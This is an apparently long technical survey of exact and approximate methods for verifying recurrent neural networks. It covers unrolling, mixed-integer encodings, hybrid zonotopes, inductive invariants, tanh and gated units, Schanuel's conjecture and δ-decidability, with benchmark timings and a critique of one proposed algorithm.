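The qualitative version of the problem is whether every possible output satisfies the condition. The quantitative version is to estimate the share of outputs that do, using random sampling and the sample-size formula that Khmelnitsky and colleagues gave for random testing. This share is measured by volume in the output set, and it can differ greatly from the proportion of inputs, which is what a developer needs to know how often a controller will fail. Suppose a network computes 0.1x + 9·ReLU(x − 0.9) for x between 0 and 1. The output is at most 0.09 for 90% of the inputs, but outputs up to 0.09 make up only 9% of the output range.

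The experiments used five very small networks with random weights. The largest had hidden layers of 7, 10, 10 and 7 units and read sequences of three items, and checking it took six seconds on average. For another network, adding up to 0.05 to one of the input numbers never changed the classification, but with a limit of 0.1, only 70.5% of the output volume kept the original class. One temporal property required the network to choose the second class whenever its three inputs kept rising. The property failed, holding for only 17.4% of the output volume. On a network that read six items, simplifying the polyhedra cut the time per check from about 14 seconds to just over one second.

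### Unrolling the network

A verifier can also describe all the regions together, without listing them, by unrolling the recurrent network for a fixed number of steps into a feedforward network and applying existing verification tools. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to a network that observes its environment and chooses actions, which affect what it observes next.

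An unrolled network receives all its inputs at the start but does not use the later ones until later layers. Akintunde and colleagues compare two ways of storing them. "Input on start" multiplies every input by the input weights immediately and stores the results. "Input on demand" stores the original inputs and multiplies each one when it is needed. In both cases the stored numbers have to bypass ReLU, which would turn negative ones into zero. In their example, each observation has two numbers and the network has 16 hidden units, so "input on start" stores 16 numbers for each waiting observation and "input on demand" stores two.

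The example is a pendulum that the network should keep upright by pushing it left or right with a fixed force. The pendulum starts upright or leaning up to π/64 radians to the right, and may already be moving further right. The property to check is that after a given number of steps it leans no more than ε to the left. With eight steps, input on start took between 240 and 693 seconds, depending on ε, while input on demand took about 0.7 seconds. With two or three steps, input on start was sometimes slightly faster. The longest run with input on demand took 32 seconds, for seven steps.

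One check found a fault in the controller. With the pendulum starting upright and at rest, the network pushed left three times in a row and let the pendulum fall past the limit of π/70. Because the method is exact, every counterexample it finds is a real run of the model. But the model only approximates the pendulum, because Akintunde and colleagues replaced the equations of motion with a ReLU network.

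### Mixed-integer encodings

The solver behind these results works on a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit computes y = ReLU(z), and z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. A variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the unit is on:

y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ uδ
y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

The constraints force y to equal z when δ = 1 and to equal zero when δ = 0. Adding the negation of the property as a constraint gives a problem that has a solution exactly when a violation exists.

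The solver first lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If this program has no solution, the property holds for all patterns. Otherwise, the solver picks a unit, tries δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately, and repeats this within each case. Whenever a case has no solution, the solver can discard every pattern that includes the choices made so far. It may therefore examine only a small fraction of the 2^(nT) patterns, although in the worst case the number it examines still grows exponentially.

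A unit needs no δ if its sum can never be negative or can never be positive, because it is then always on or always off. Good bounds on the sums can therefore save a great deal of work. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, illustrate this with a small recurrent network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1:

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
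zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁), with z₀ = 0

The value of z is always zero, because both units receive the same inputs and y₁ can never exceed y₂. The mixed-integer encoding retains this connection and proves that z stays at zero. Separate bounds on the two units give only y₁ ≤ 1 and y₂ ≥ 0. These allow z to grow by 1 at every step, so they cannot rule out a value of 3 after three steps. The bounds still help by showing that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, which means the second unit is always on and needs no δ.

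The size of the encoding also depends on how it handles memory. The action at step 7 depends on seven observations and the action at step 8 on eight, and the 2019 method builds a separate unrolled network for each action. For the pendulum with eight steps, this took 4,970 variables with input on demand and 11,130 with input on start. A later method by Hosseini and Lomuscio keeps the hidden state as a variable, so each step adds only one copy of the update. The 2025 version first tries to prove the property from bounds alone. If that fails, it uses the bounds to remove unnecessary switches.

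Hosseini and colleagues compared the three methods on a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units that steers a simulated lunar lander in wind. The property is that the lander tilts by less than π/20 after exactly t steps. The times are in seconds, with a limit of 10,000:

| Steps | 2019 method | Hidden state as a variable | With bounds added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 6.7 | Under 0.1 |
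| 3 | 437.1 | 27.1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 7,972.0 | 80.4 | 49.6 |
| 8 | Out of time | 393.9 | 287.4 |
| 10 | Out of time | 2,241.2 | 553.3 |

The reported speed-up over the previous best method is about an order of magnitude. It is larger at one or two steps, where bounds alone are enough, but only about fourfold at ten steps. With 64 units and ten steps there are up to 2⁶⁴⁰ pattern sequences, so the solver is clearly ruling out nearly all of them without examining them individually.

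### Hybrid zonotopes

With mixed-integer programming, each question requires solving a separate program. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks via Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu (2026) instead compute the exact reachable set, which can then be used for several questions. They represent it as a hybrid zonotope, which combines continuous coordinates, binary coordinates and linear equations. Xie and colleagues use the same representation in their work on piecewise-affine systems.

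The system consists of two ReLU recurrent networks, one that imitates a physical process and one that controls it. The algorithm passes the set through the networks layer by layer. At each unit, it first uses a fast bounding method to check whether the unit can be on for some points in the set and off for others. If the unit is always on or always off, its update is affine and the description of the set does not grow. Otherwise, the algorithm adds one binary coordinate to choose between the two pieces of ReLU, along with four continuous coordinates and three equations.

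If units are undecided N times in total over the run, the description grows by N binary coordinates, 4N continuous coordinates and 3N equations. This growth is only linear in N, but testing whether the set meets an unsafe region requires solving a mixed-integer program, which can take exponential time.

Zhang and Xu store pairs of a starting state and the state it leads to after t steps. To obtain Post over t steps, they restrict the first member of the pair to the chosen starting states and read off the second. To obtain Pre from the same pairs, they restrict the second member to a target set and read off the first. Pre usually takes more computation, because the pairs must cover the whole state space instead of a small starting set.

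The user can also limit the number of binary coordinates. The algorithm then keeps ReLU exact for some units and replaces it with a triangle that contains its graph for the others. For a unit whose sum lies between l and u, the triangle has area −lu/2. The algorithm uses this area to measure the harm approximation would do, and keeps ReLU exact for the units with the largest areas. The result is an over-approximation that never gets larger when the limit is raised.

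In the first of two examples, a network with ten hidden units imitates a moving object together with its controller. The computed set after five steps shrinks as the limit rises. In the second example, a network with four memory units imitates two carts connected by springs and dampers, and another with eight memory units controls them. The initial set allows each position to vary by 0.5 and each speed by 0.25.

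| Time step | Undecided units so far | Binary coordinates added | Continuous coordinates added | Equations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 36 | 27 |

The initial state counts as step 1, so reaching step 5 takes four updates. These evaluate the 12 memory units 48 times, which would allow 2⁴⁸ pattern sequences. Only nine of these evaluations are undecided, so there are at most 2⁹ = 512. The small starting set helps keep the number low, since a larger one would leave more units undecided. Zhang and Xu also worked backwards from an unsafe region to find the starting states that lead into it by step 5. They give no run times, so the examples do not show how the method would perform on larger networks.

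### Invariants that depend on time

All these methods stop after a fixed number of steps and need more computation as that number grows. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) replace the memory with an ordinary input and bound its values with a linear function of time. This produces a feedforward network almost the same size as the original, with no need to copy the network for each step.

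Their example has one unit, which computes hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) from inputs between −3 and 3 and starts with a memory of zero. The claim is that h stays below 16 for the first five steps. A suitable invariant is that the memory at step t is at most 3(t − 1). Two queries about a feedforward network prove the claim:

1. **Is the bound an invariant?** It holds at step 1, when the memory is zero. If the memory is at most 3(t − 1), adding an input of at most 3 gives at most 3t, which is the bound for the next step.
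2. **Does the bound imply the claim?** At step 5 or earlier, h is at most 15, so it stays below 16.

The algorithm finds the slope of the bound by binary search. The bound is too tight if the first query fails and too loose if the second fails. When a layer has several units, changing the bound for one can invalidate the bounds for the others, so the algorithm uses a mixed-integer program to find all the slopes in the layer together.

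A successful search proves the property, but only for a stated number of steps. In the example, inputs of 3 produce h = 18 at step 6, so the claim would be false without that limit. A failed search is inconclusive, because the property may be false or its proof may need a non-linear invariant.

Jacoby and colleagues tested six networks that identify a speaker from a voice sample. Each had about 220 neurons, of which only 2 to 16 had memory and the rest were in feedforward layers. They tested each network on 25 inputs at every horizon from 2 to 20 steps, which gave 2,850 queries. Each query checked whether changing the input numbers by at most 0.01 could raise the score of the second-ranked speaker to that of the first. The tool proved this impossible in 1,919 cases, or 67%, and could not settle the other 931. These proofs do not establish full robustness, because one of the other 18 speakers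 could still overtake the first.

The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 5,701 seconds. On a smaller network, the tool settled a query with 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the 2019 unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours. The tool proved fewer cases at longer horizons, even though the computation it needs hardly depends on their length. A linear bound keeps growing with time, but the values in these networks usually do not, so the bound becomes less accurate.

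### Proving and disproving properties without a time limit

No algorithm can settle every unbounded property of ReLU networks, but Hosseini and colleagues adapt three procedures from hardware verification that can settle some of them. Simple path unrolling checks all runs up to a chosen number of steps. Lasso search looks for a run that returns to an earlier state, which it can then repeat for ever. The third procedure looks for an inductive invariant. The table shows which verdicts each can give, although any of them may also end without one:

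| Procedure | Always φ | Eventually φ | ψ until φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path unrolling | Disprove | Prove | Prove or disprove |
| Lasso search | Neither | Disprove | Disprove |
| Inductive invariant | Prove | Disprove | Disprove |

#### Path unrolling

A single state that violates φ within k steps disproves "always φ". To prove "eventually φ", the verifier shows that every run reaches φ within k steps. It has to consider these steps together, because if some runs reach φ only at step 2 and the others only at step 3, "φ at step 2 or 3" holds for every run, but neither "φ at step 2" nor "φ at step 3" does. Hosseini and colleagues' proof that bounded properties are decidable treats the steps separately and so does not account for this case, but the result is still correct because one mixed-integer program can cover the whole path.

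Path unrolling also needs a single number of steps that is enough for every starting state. No such number exists for the clip version of the doubling machine when it can start at any positive value, so none of the three procedures can prove that it eventually reaches 0.5, although a ranking function can.

#### Lasso search

If a run repeats a state before reaching φ, the loop disproves "eventually φ". From −0.1, the clip machine moves through −0.2, −0.4 and −0.8 to −1 and stays there, so this search can prove that it never reaches 0.5. The search finds nothing if the violating run never repeats a state. For example, h′ = h/2 started at 0.5 keeps producing new states but never reaches 1. The invariant "h is between 0 and 0.5" proves that it never does.

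The search must find one run that returns to its own earlier state. Hosseini and colleagues define a lasso this way, but their printed algorithm only checks whether the sets of states at two steps overlap, which can give a wrong answer. Suppose the clip machine starts anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3. After one step its state lies between 0.2 and 0.6, which overlaps the starting set, so the algorithm would report that some run never reaches 0.5, even though every run does within three steps. Requiring a run's final state to equal one of its own earlier states would correct the error.

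#### Inductive invariants

To prove "always φ", Hosseini and colleagues look for an inductive invariant whose states all satisfy φ. They do this in two ways:

- **From the starting states:** apply Post repeatedly and collect the results until a step adds no new states. This gives the smallest invariant, but the process may never end.
- **From the whole state space:** apply Post repeatedly until every state in the result satisfies φ. If the runs from the real starting states also satisfy φ up to that point, they always will.

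The second way can work even when the first does not finish. For example, the machine x′ = x/2 + 1/4 runs on the interval from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.6, and the property to prove is "x is always at most 0.8". The run approaches 0.5 without reaching it, so the collection of states reached from the start never stops growing. But one step from anywhere in the interval gives a value between 0.25 and 0.75. Since the starting value is also below 0.8, this proves the property.

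#### Results on small controllers

In one experiment, networks had to balance a pole on a moving cart indefinitely, keeping the pole's angle below a limit and the cart near the centre. For a network with two layers of 16 units, the search found invariants for all four angle limits in 5 to 12 seconds. A network with a single layer of 16 units failed at all four limits, and the search found each violation in less than three seconds. For a network with a single layer of 32 units, the search proved the strictest limit, π/40, in 41 seconds. That proof also covers the looser limits, but separate searches for two of them ran out of time and the third took more than two hours.

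"Eventually" properties were harder to check. Three networks had to swing a pendulum up until it was nearly upright, and the search went up to 20 steps. The checks took between 32 and 183 seconds for the network with 10 units, and between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds for the one with 20 units. For the network with two layers of 10 units, three of the four checks ran out of time. Bounds alone never settled the property. As with the 2019 pendulum, the results apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics.

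The control-rod requirement nests one temporal operator inside another. Hosseini and colleagues tested nested formulas only with limits of up to nine steps on each operator, using agents with two layers of eight units, and the run time grew almost exponentially with the limit. If the plant's operators can set a deadline for lowering the rod, the verifier can instead add a counter to the state that records how long a high temperature has gone without a response. The requirement then becomes "the counter never exceeds the deadline", which an inductive invariant can prove for runs of any length.

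## Why smooth activations and gates break the region method

Exact methods for ReLU networks work because every set they compute is a finite union of polytopes. Smooth activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid σ(z) = eᶻ/(eᶻ + 1), produce sets outside this class, and so do the products in an LSTM's gates. Larger classes of sets stay closed under Pre and Boolean operations, but algorithms for testing whether such a set is empty are either very slow or not known to exist.

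### Curved images and preimages

Suppose the weighted sums of two tanh units range over the line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 1). Applying tanh to each coordinate moves the far end to about (0.964, 0.762) and bends the segment into a curve. Where the first coordinate is 0.482, the curve's second coordinate is 0.257, while that of the chord between its ends is 0.381. The curve contains no straight piece, so no finite union of polytopes can equal it.

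This curve still has a simple description. Because tanh(2s) = 2 tanh(s)/(1 + tanh²(s)), its points satisfy x(1 + y²) = 2y, and a program that worked with polynomial inequalities could store it. But if the network's next step sends (x, y) to (tanh x, tanh y), a theorem Ax published in 1971 implies that the new curve satisfies no polynomial equation, so the program could not store it.

Preimages can take one step longer to become curved. Since tanh is increasing, tanh(z) ≥ c exactly when z ≥ artanh(c), where artanh is the inverse of tanh. If a label marks the region h₁ ≥ 0.5, the states that step into it are those whose first weighted sum is at least artanh(0.5) = (ln 3)/2 ≈ 0.549. This boundary is flat, but it usually runs at an angle to the axes, so the next Pre has a curved boundary defined by a sum of several tanh terms.

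For example, suppose a network applies tanh to each of two coordinates, and the target is h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1. The target's Pre is the set where tanh(h₁) + tanh(h₂) ≤ 1. The states (1, 0.243) and (0.243, 1) are both in this set, but the state halfway between them is not, because its sum is about 1.10. Pre of this flat-sided region is therefore not even convex, and each further round of refinement nests another layer of tanh inside the inequality.

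A ReLU network can have too many starting regions to list, though each has a simple shape, whereas a tanh network with one yes/no label starts with only two regions, and their boundaries become hard to describe after a few rounds.

Even a ReLU network can have curved regions if the property is curved. Many classifiers end with softmax, which Bollig defines as e^(xᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(xⱼ) over all classes j. With two classes, "class 1 has a probability of at least 0.9" is the linear condition x₁ − x₂ ≥ ln 9. With three classes, the same property becomes e^(x₂−x₁) + e^(x₃−x₁) ≤ 1/9, which has a curved boundary. But the condition that class 1 has the highest probability is linear for any number of classes.

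### Cuts on the tanh doubling machine

On a line, tanh maps intervals to intervals, so curved boundaries cannot occur. The doubling machine h′ = tanh(2h) shows the difficulty that remains. A state reaches at least 0.5 in one step if 2h ≥ (ln 3)/2, so the first new cut is at (ln 3)/4. Each later cut is half the artanh of the previous one.

| Round | Cut for h′ = clip(2h) | Cut for h′ = tanh(2h) | Approximate value |
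|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | (ln 3)/4 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 1/8 | ¼ ln((4 + ln 3)/(4 − ln 3)) | 0.141 |
| 3 | 1/16 | ½ artanh of the previous cut | 0.071 |

Near zero, tanh(2h) is almost equal to 2h, so with tanh too, each new cut falls at roughly half the previous one and the refinement never ends. Smoothness alone does not cause this, since some smooth machines have a very small bisimulation. For example, the machine h′ = tanh(h/2) sends every state between −1 and 1 to a value below 0.47, so both starting regions, below 0.5 and at least 0.5, lead only to the region below 0.5, and neither needs splitting.

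Smoothness makes the cuts harder to compare. When cuts are fractions, a program can always tell whether two of them are equal. It can calculate a cut such as (ln 3)/4 to any number of digits, and if this differs from another cut, enough digits will show it. But if the two are equal, agreement to a million digits does not prove it, and the program may never establish that the region between them is empty. For the doubling machine, it is easy to prove that each cut lies below the one before, but a general verifier needs a test that works for every machine.

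### Arithmetic with the exponential function

Allowing more sets easily restores closure. Let the class contain every set definable by a formula that uses addition, multiplication, comparison, the exponential function, logical connectives, and "for all" and "there exists" over the real numbers. The equation y(e²ˣ + 1) = e²ˣ − 1 expresses y = tanh(x). Pre(Y) then has the formula "there is an input x such that f(h, x) lies in Y", and intersections and differences have formulas too. Testing whether a set is empty now means deciding whether the sentence "there is a state in this set" is true.

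Tarski found an algorithm that does this for formulas without the exponential function by removing the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" one by one. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² ≥ 4c. It can also turn the definition of Pre into a direct condition on the current state. However, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) note in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* that removing quantifiers takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, even for linear formulas.

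Tarski also asked whether the problem stays decidable when formulas can use the exponential function. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) summarises the known results. An example by Osgood shows that some of these formulas have no quantifier-free equivalent. Wilkie proved in 1996 that every formula is equivalent to one whose only quantifiers are "there exists", and that every set these formulas define has finitely many connected pieces. In the same year, Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the problem is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true, and that decidability is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture.

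Schanuel's conjecture states that if the numbers z₁, …, zₙ are linearly independent over the rationals, then some n of the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, e^(z₁), …, e^(zₙ) do not jointly satisfy any nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients. Applied to 1 and e, it implies that no such equation links e and eᵉ. The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem proves the case in which every zᵢ is a root of a nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients.

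The conjecture matters for verification because an emptiness test has to determine whether an expression containing exponentials is exactly zero. Roughly, the conjecture is that such an expression equals zero only for algebraic reasons. If this is true, a program could search for an algebraic reason while calculating more digits, and one of the two would eventually show whether the expression is zero.

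Schanuel's conjecture was still open in October 2026. That month, *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (Kojelis and Lutz, 2026) described it as a famous open problem, and *Counting Bessel zeros and applications* (2026) treated it as an unproved assumption.

Berarducci and Gallinaro's own result gives a simple decision procedure in principle. They list axioms for an ordered field with an exponential function, mainly that the function is its own derivative and that every non-empty bounded set a formula can define has a least upper bound. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, these axioms prove or refute every sentence about real arithmetic with the exponential function. A program can therefore generate all proofs from the axioms until it finds one for the sentence or its negation. If the conjecture is false, any answer the program gives is still correct,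 because the axioms hold for the real numbers, but the search might never end for some sentences. Even if the conjecture is true, there is no useful limit on how long the search may take.

### From exponentials to neural networks

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects Tarski's question to the verification of feedforward networks. Verification here means deciding whether some input and its output satisfy a given condition, such as one that describes a violation. The equation (eˣ + 1)y = eˣ can replace a sigmoid unit y = σ(x), so a decision procedure for arithmetic with exponentials would also decide verification for feedforward networks with sigmoid units.

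Isac and colleagues also proved the converse for networks that can combine sigmoid, tanh and a less common activation function called NLReLU, which computes ln(ReLU(x) + 1). For x between 0 and 1, these three functions are enough to express a logarithm:

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x

Logarithms and addition can express multiplication, because ln a + ln b = ln(ab). A result by Macintyre and Wilkie then extends the argument to all sentences with the exponential function. Verification of networks with this mixture of units is therefore decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

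The converse depends on NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues left removing that dependence for later work. For networks with only tanh or sigmoid units, their argument shows that verification is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true, but not that it is as hard as Tarski's problem. They also cite Ivanov and colleagues' earlier result that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer.

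Unrolling a tanh recurrent network for T steps gives a feedforward network, so checks with a fixed horizon are also decidable if the conjecture is true. The same holds for gated networks, because the formulas can already express multiplication. Kilian and Siegelmann's construction shows that without a fixed horizon, reachability is undecidable for sigmoid networks, whether or not the conjecture is true.

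### Answers with a small tolerance

Exact equality causes most of this trouble, and a verifier can avoid it by accepting a small error. Gao and colleagues proved that an algorithm can do this for a wide range of functions, including exp, sin and the solutions of many differential equations. The algorithm takes a positive number δ and a sentence whose variables all range over bounded intervals. It reports either that the sentence is true or that a slightly stricter version, its δ-strengthening, is false. For example, strengthening "x > 0" gives "x > δ". If both reports would be correct, the algorithm can give either one.

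The algorithm turns the sentence into a formula for the margin by which it is true. It replaces each inequality t ≥ 0 with the value t, "and" with a minimum, "or" with a maximum, "for all" with a minimum over the interval, and "there exists" with a maximum over the interval. It then calculates the margin to within δ/4. If the result is at least δ/2, the true margin is above δ/4, so the sentence is true. Otherwise the true margin is below 3δ/4, so the δ-strengthening is false.

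Suppose we want to prove that every start from 0.15 to 1 on the tanh doubling machine leads to a state of at least 0.5 after two steps. The smallest state after two steps is about 0.5246, so the claim holds by a margin of 0.0246. The algorithm proves the original claim with δ = 0.01, but with δ = 0.1 it can report only that the strengthened claim is false.

If the starting interval instead begins exactly at the second cut, near 0.141, the claim is still true but the margin is zero. The algorithm returns that the strengthened claim is false, however small δ is. It returns the same answer if the interval begins at 0.13, where the original claim is false. A dual version of the algorithm can separate false claims from borderline ones, because it returns either that the claim is false or that a slightly weaker claim is true. Running both versions with smaller and smaller δ settles every claim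 whose margin is not exactly zero.

Gao and colleagues proved that both the bounds and the tolerance are necessary if the formulas may use arbitrary computable functions. For instance, one can define a number aₙ that is positive if the nth computer program halts and zero if it never does. A computer can calculate aₙ to any precision, but no algorithm can determine for every n whether aₙ is exactly zero.

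With tolerance, smooth activations need not be harder than ReLU in the worst case. Gao and colleagues proved that deciding sentences whose only quantifier is "there exists", with functions such as exp, is NP-complete when a tolerance is allowed. Exact verification of feedforward ReLU networks is also NP-complete. Isac and colleagues add a few units to the network for each condition in the property, which reduces verification to checking whether a single output can reach zero. For example, −ReLU(−y₁) − ReLU(−y₂) is at least zero exactly when y₁ and y₂ both are. They showed that, with a tolerance on the output, this check is NP-complete for sigmoid and ReLU networks.

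A long horizon can make these checks slow. Gao and colleagues' result assumes that the functions in the logical sentence stay easy to evaluate, and they warn that evaluating nested functions can take exponential time. Unrolling a network adds one layer of nesting per step. A verifier can avoid the nesting by giving each intermediate state its own variable, but then the tolerance applies to every step, so a reported violation may be a run that deviates slightly from the network's rule at each one.

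The sentence also has to fix the number of steps, so a δ-decision cannot directly prove that a property holds forever. It can check a proposed invariant, since that involves only one step. For the condition h ≥ 0.5 on the tanh doubling machine, the margin after one step is tanh(1) − 0.5, about 0.26, so any smaller δ is enough to prove that the condition is an invariant. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes dReal, a solver based on this theory that handles non-linear formulas and produces proofs of its answers.

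### Products in gated networks

An LSTM updates every component of its memory vector c by the rule

c′ = f·c + i·g

Here f and i are gates, g is the new content, and all three depend on the previous hidden state. Even if we replace every sigmoid and tanh with a clipped straight line, f·c is still a product of two quantities that depend on the state.

The effect also appears in a smaller machine, where g and c lie between 0 and 1 and the update is g′ = g and c′ = g·c. The update turns the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) into part of a parabola, because it moves the point (g, g) to (g, g²). At g = 0.5, the parabola is at c = 0.25, while the original segment is at c = 0.5. Pre of the region c ≥ 0.25 is the set where g·c ≥ 0.25, which has a hyperbola as its boundary.

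Each step raises the degree of the polynomials. In this machine, the memory after t steps is gᵗ·c, which has degree t + 1. If a unit acts as its own gate, with h′ = h·h, the degree doubles with each step and reaches 1,024 after ten steps.

Gates with piecewise-linear activations nevertheless cause less trouble in theory than tanh. The sets that arise are all semialgebraic, meaning that they are defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities combined with "and" and "or". This class is closed under Pre and Boolean operations, and Tarski's algorithm can test whether a set is empty. Such a network therefore meets every requirement of partition refinement except termination, although the calculations may be far too slow in practice. An ordinary LSTM has sigmoid gates and tanh units, so its regions involve exponentials as well as products.

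Some gates keep the regions flat. A gate that outputs only 0 or 1 either erases the memory or copies it, and both operations are affine. If a gate depends only on the current symbol from a finite alphabet, as in the diagonal state space models that Alsmann and Lange studied, the memory update is a fixed affine map for each symbol.

### Aoshima and Usui's algorithm

After rejecting the existing methods, Aoshima and Usui propose to compute fixpoints of the modal µ-calculus directly on sets of hidden states. For the control-rod requirement, a least fixpoint gives the states from which every run eventually lowers the rod. A greatest fixpoint then gives the states from which this happens after every high temperature. The algorithm computes the corresponding set for the negated formula, which contains the states that can violate the requirement. If the network's initial state lies outside this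 set, the requirement holds. (One sentence of the poster reverses the two outcomes, but its flowchart has them the right way round.)

If the initial state lies inside the set, the algorithm looks for an input sequence that produces a violation. It uses backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, but adjusts the inputs instead of the weights. It minimises a quantity that is zero when the state at every step lies in the set computed for that step, and positive otherwise. Aoshima and Usui exclude the operator ◇ from specifications so that a single run is always enough as a counterexample.

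The algorithm represents sets as constrained zonotopes. For a fixed matrix G and vector c, a constrained zonotope consists of all points Gξ + c where every coordinate of ξ lies between −1 and 1 and ξ satisfies some linear equations. Such a set is always a convex polytope. Aoshima and Usui write that constrained zonotopes are closed under linear maps, intersection and "bounded monotone element-wise activation functions", and conclude that these sets can express the image and inverse image of any layer.

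The claim about activation functions is false for the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 1). This segment is a constrained zonotope and tanh is bounded and monotone, but tanh maps the segment to a curve. Even clip is a counterexample, because it maps the segment to a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) and then to (1, 1). This path is not convex, although it is exactly a union of two segments. The claim does hold for axis-aligned boxes, since tanh maps each one to another axis-aligned box.

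The fixpoint calculations also require unions, and the union of two convex sets is often not convex.

Aoshima and Usui call their calculation approximate, so one could repair the algorithm by enclosing each awkward set in a larger constrained zonotope. Proofs would remain valid, as with any over-approximation. However, the poster assumes that an initial state inside the computed set shows that the network violates the specification, and this would no longer hold for the enlarged set.

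Aoshima and Usui recognise that the fixpoint calculations may never end, but using approximate sets does not by itself fix this. Stopping early is safe for a greatest fixpoint, whose sets shrink towards the answer, but not for a least fixpoint, whose sets grow towards it. The algorithm needs a least fixpoint to find the states that can violate the control-rod requirement, because it must collect every state from which a run can reach a high temperature that never gets a response. If it stops early, it could miss the initial state and certify an unsafe network.

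The poster contains no experiments and describes implementation as future work. Aoshima and Usui expect that limiting the size of the matrices and equations will be the hardest numerical step. They acknowledge that constrained zonotopes are not closed under the component-wise products in gates, so the proposal does not yet cover LSTMs.

### Non-linear systems with a finite bisimulation

A system with curved sets can still have a finite bisimulation. In *O-Minimal Hybrid Systems* (2000), Lafferriere, Pappas and Sastry proved that one exists for a large class of hybrid automata whose variables can follow curved paths between jumps. The term "o-minimal" comes from logic. Berarducci and Gallinaro explain that a system of arithmetic is o-minimal if every set of real numbers its formulas define is a finite union of intervals. Arithmetic with the exponential function is o-minimal, but adding the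 sine function removes this property because sin x = 0 has infinitely many separate solutions.

The theorem has two main conditions. The paths and all the relevant sets must be definable in an o-minimal arithmetic, which limits how often a path can cross from one region to another. Each jump must reset the variables to values that do not depend on their old ones.

A tank provides a simple example. Its temperature above that of the room falls from T₀ to T₀e⁻ᵗ after time t. Once it is between 1 and 2 degrees, a heater can set it to any value from 8 to 9, and it never falls below 1. If the label records whether the temperature is at least 5, four regions are enough:

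| Temperature | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| 8 to 9 | Cools through all the lower regions |
| 5 up to 8 | Cools through the two lower regions |
| Between 2 and 5 | Cools into the region from 1 to 2 |
| 1 to 2 | Cools further or jumps to any value from 8 to 9 |

If we ignore how long the cooling takes, the same choices are available at every temperature in a region. The boundary at 8 does not create a cut in the lowest region, because a jump from 1.1 degrees can end at the same temperatures as a jump from 1.9. In general, Pre of a region through such a jump contains either all the states that can make the jump or none of them. Refinement therefore cannot carry cuts back through a series of jumps.

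The theorem guarantees that a finite bisimulation exists, but computing it still requires an emptiness test. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) notes that semialgebraic sets form the only o-minimal system known to have a decidable theory. So if the paths involve exponentials, the algorithm may face the same unresolved problem that arises for tanh networks.

A tanh network satisfies the condition on definable sets, since formulas with exponentials can define its update rule. It normally fails the condition on jumps, because each new hidden state depends on the old one. However, some networks return to a fixed hidden state after every sequence. If sequences have at most T items, this reset removes the dependence on earlier states in the way the theorem requires. If the state also records the position in the sequence, each round of refinement carries cuts back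 one position and no cut crosses the reset, so the refinement ends after about T rounds, even though the boundaries may be curved.

### The part that non-linearity plays

The table shows how the update rule affects each requirement when the verifier works with exact sets and real numbers.

| Units in the network | Sets that stay closed | Emptiness test | Does refinement always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
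| ReLU or clip | Finite unions of polyhedra | Linear programming | No |
| ReLU or clip, with gates | Semialgebraic sets | Decidable, but can be very slow | No |
| tanh or sigmoid, with or without gates | Sets defined with exponentials | Decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true | No |

Aoshima and Usui are therefore right that non-linearity makes regions harder to represent, provided that "non-linear" means smooth or gated. Formulas can still describe these regions exactly, but a verifier also has to calculate with the formulas, and no one has proved that it always can when they contain exponentials. Endless refinement and undecidability already occur with clipped and ReLU units, so this kind of non-linearity does not explain them. A verifier can still prove a property whose margin is large enough to allow each curved set to be replaced by a slightly larger one with flat sides.

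## Enclosing the network's behaviour with simpler sets

Affine pieces can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set as closely as desired, so it seems possible to avoid the curved sets that tanh produces by converting the network into a piecewise-affine machine and applying the polytope method to that. If the pieces stay within e of the true update in every coordinate, the verifier can account for the error by adding an arbitrary disturbance of up to e per coordinate to each step of the converted machine. The machine's runs then include every run of the real network. Yordanov and Belta's method already accepts such disturbances, because it lets the vector in each mode vary within a polytope.

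The conversion works for one or two units. For larger networks, it needs too many pieces, and over long runs the error can grow until the result is useless.

### The number of pieces

Suppose we approximate tanh with straight lines joining points on its curve, spaced w apart along the horizontal axis. The error is at most w²/8 times the largest second derivative of tanh, which is 4/(3√3), or about 0.77. Keeping the error within 0.001 requires w to be at most 0.102, so the range from −3 to 3 needs 59 pieces. Each unit has its own curve, and each combination of pieces across the units can be a separate mode.

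| Error allowed per unit | Pieces per unit | Combinations for 2 units | Combinations for 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 36 | 6 × 10⁷ |
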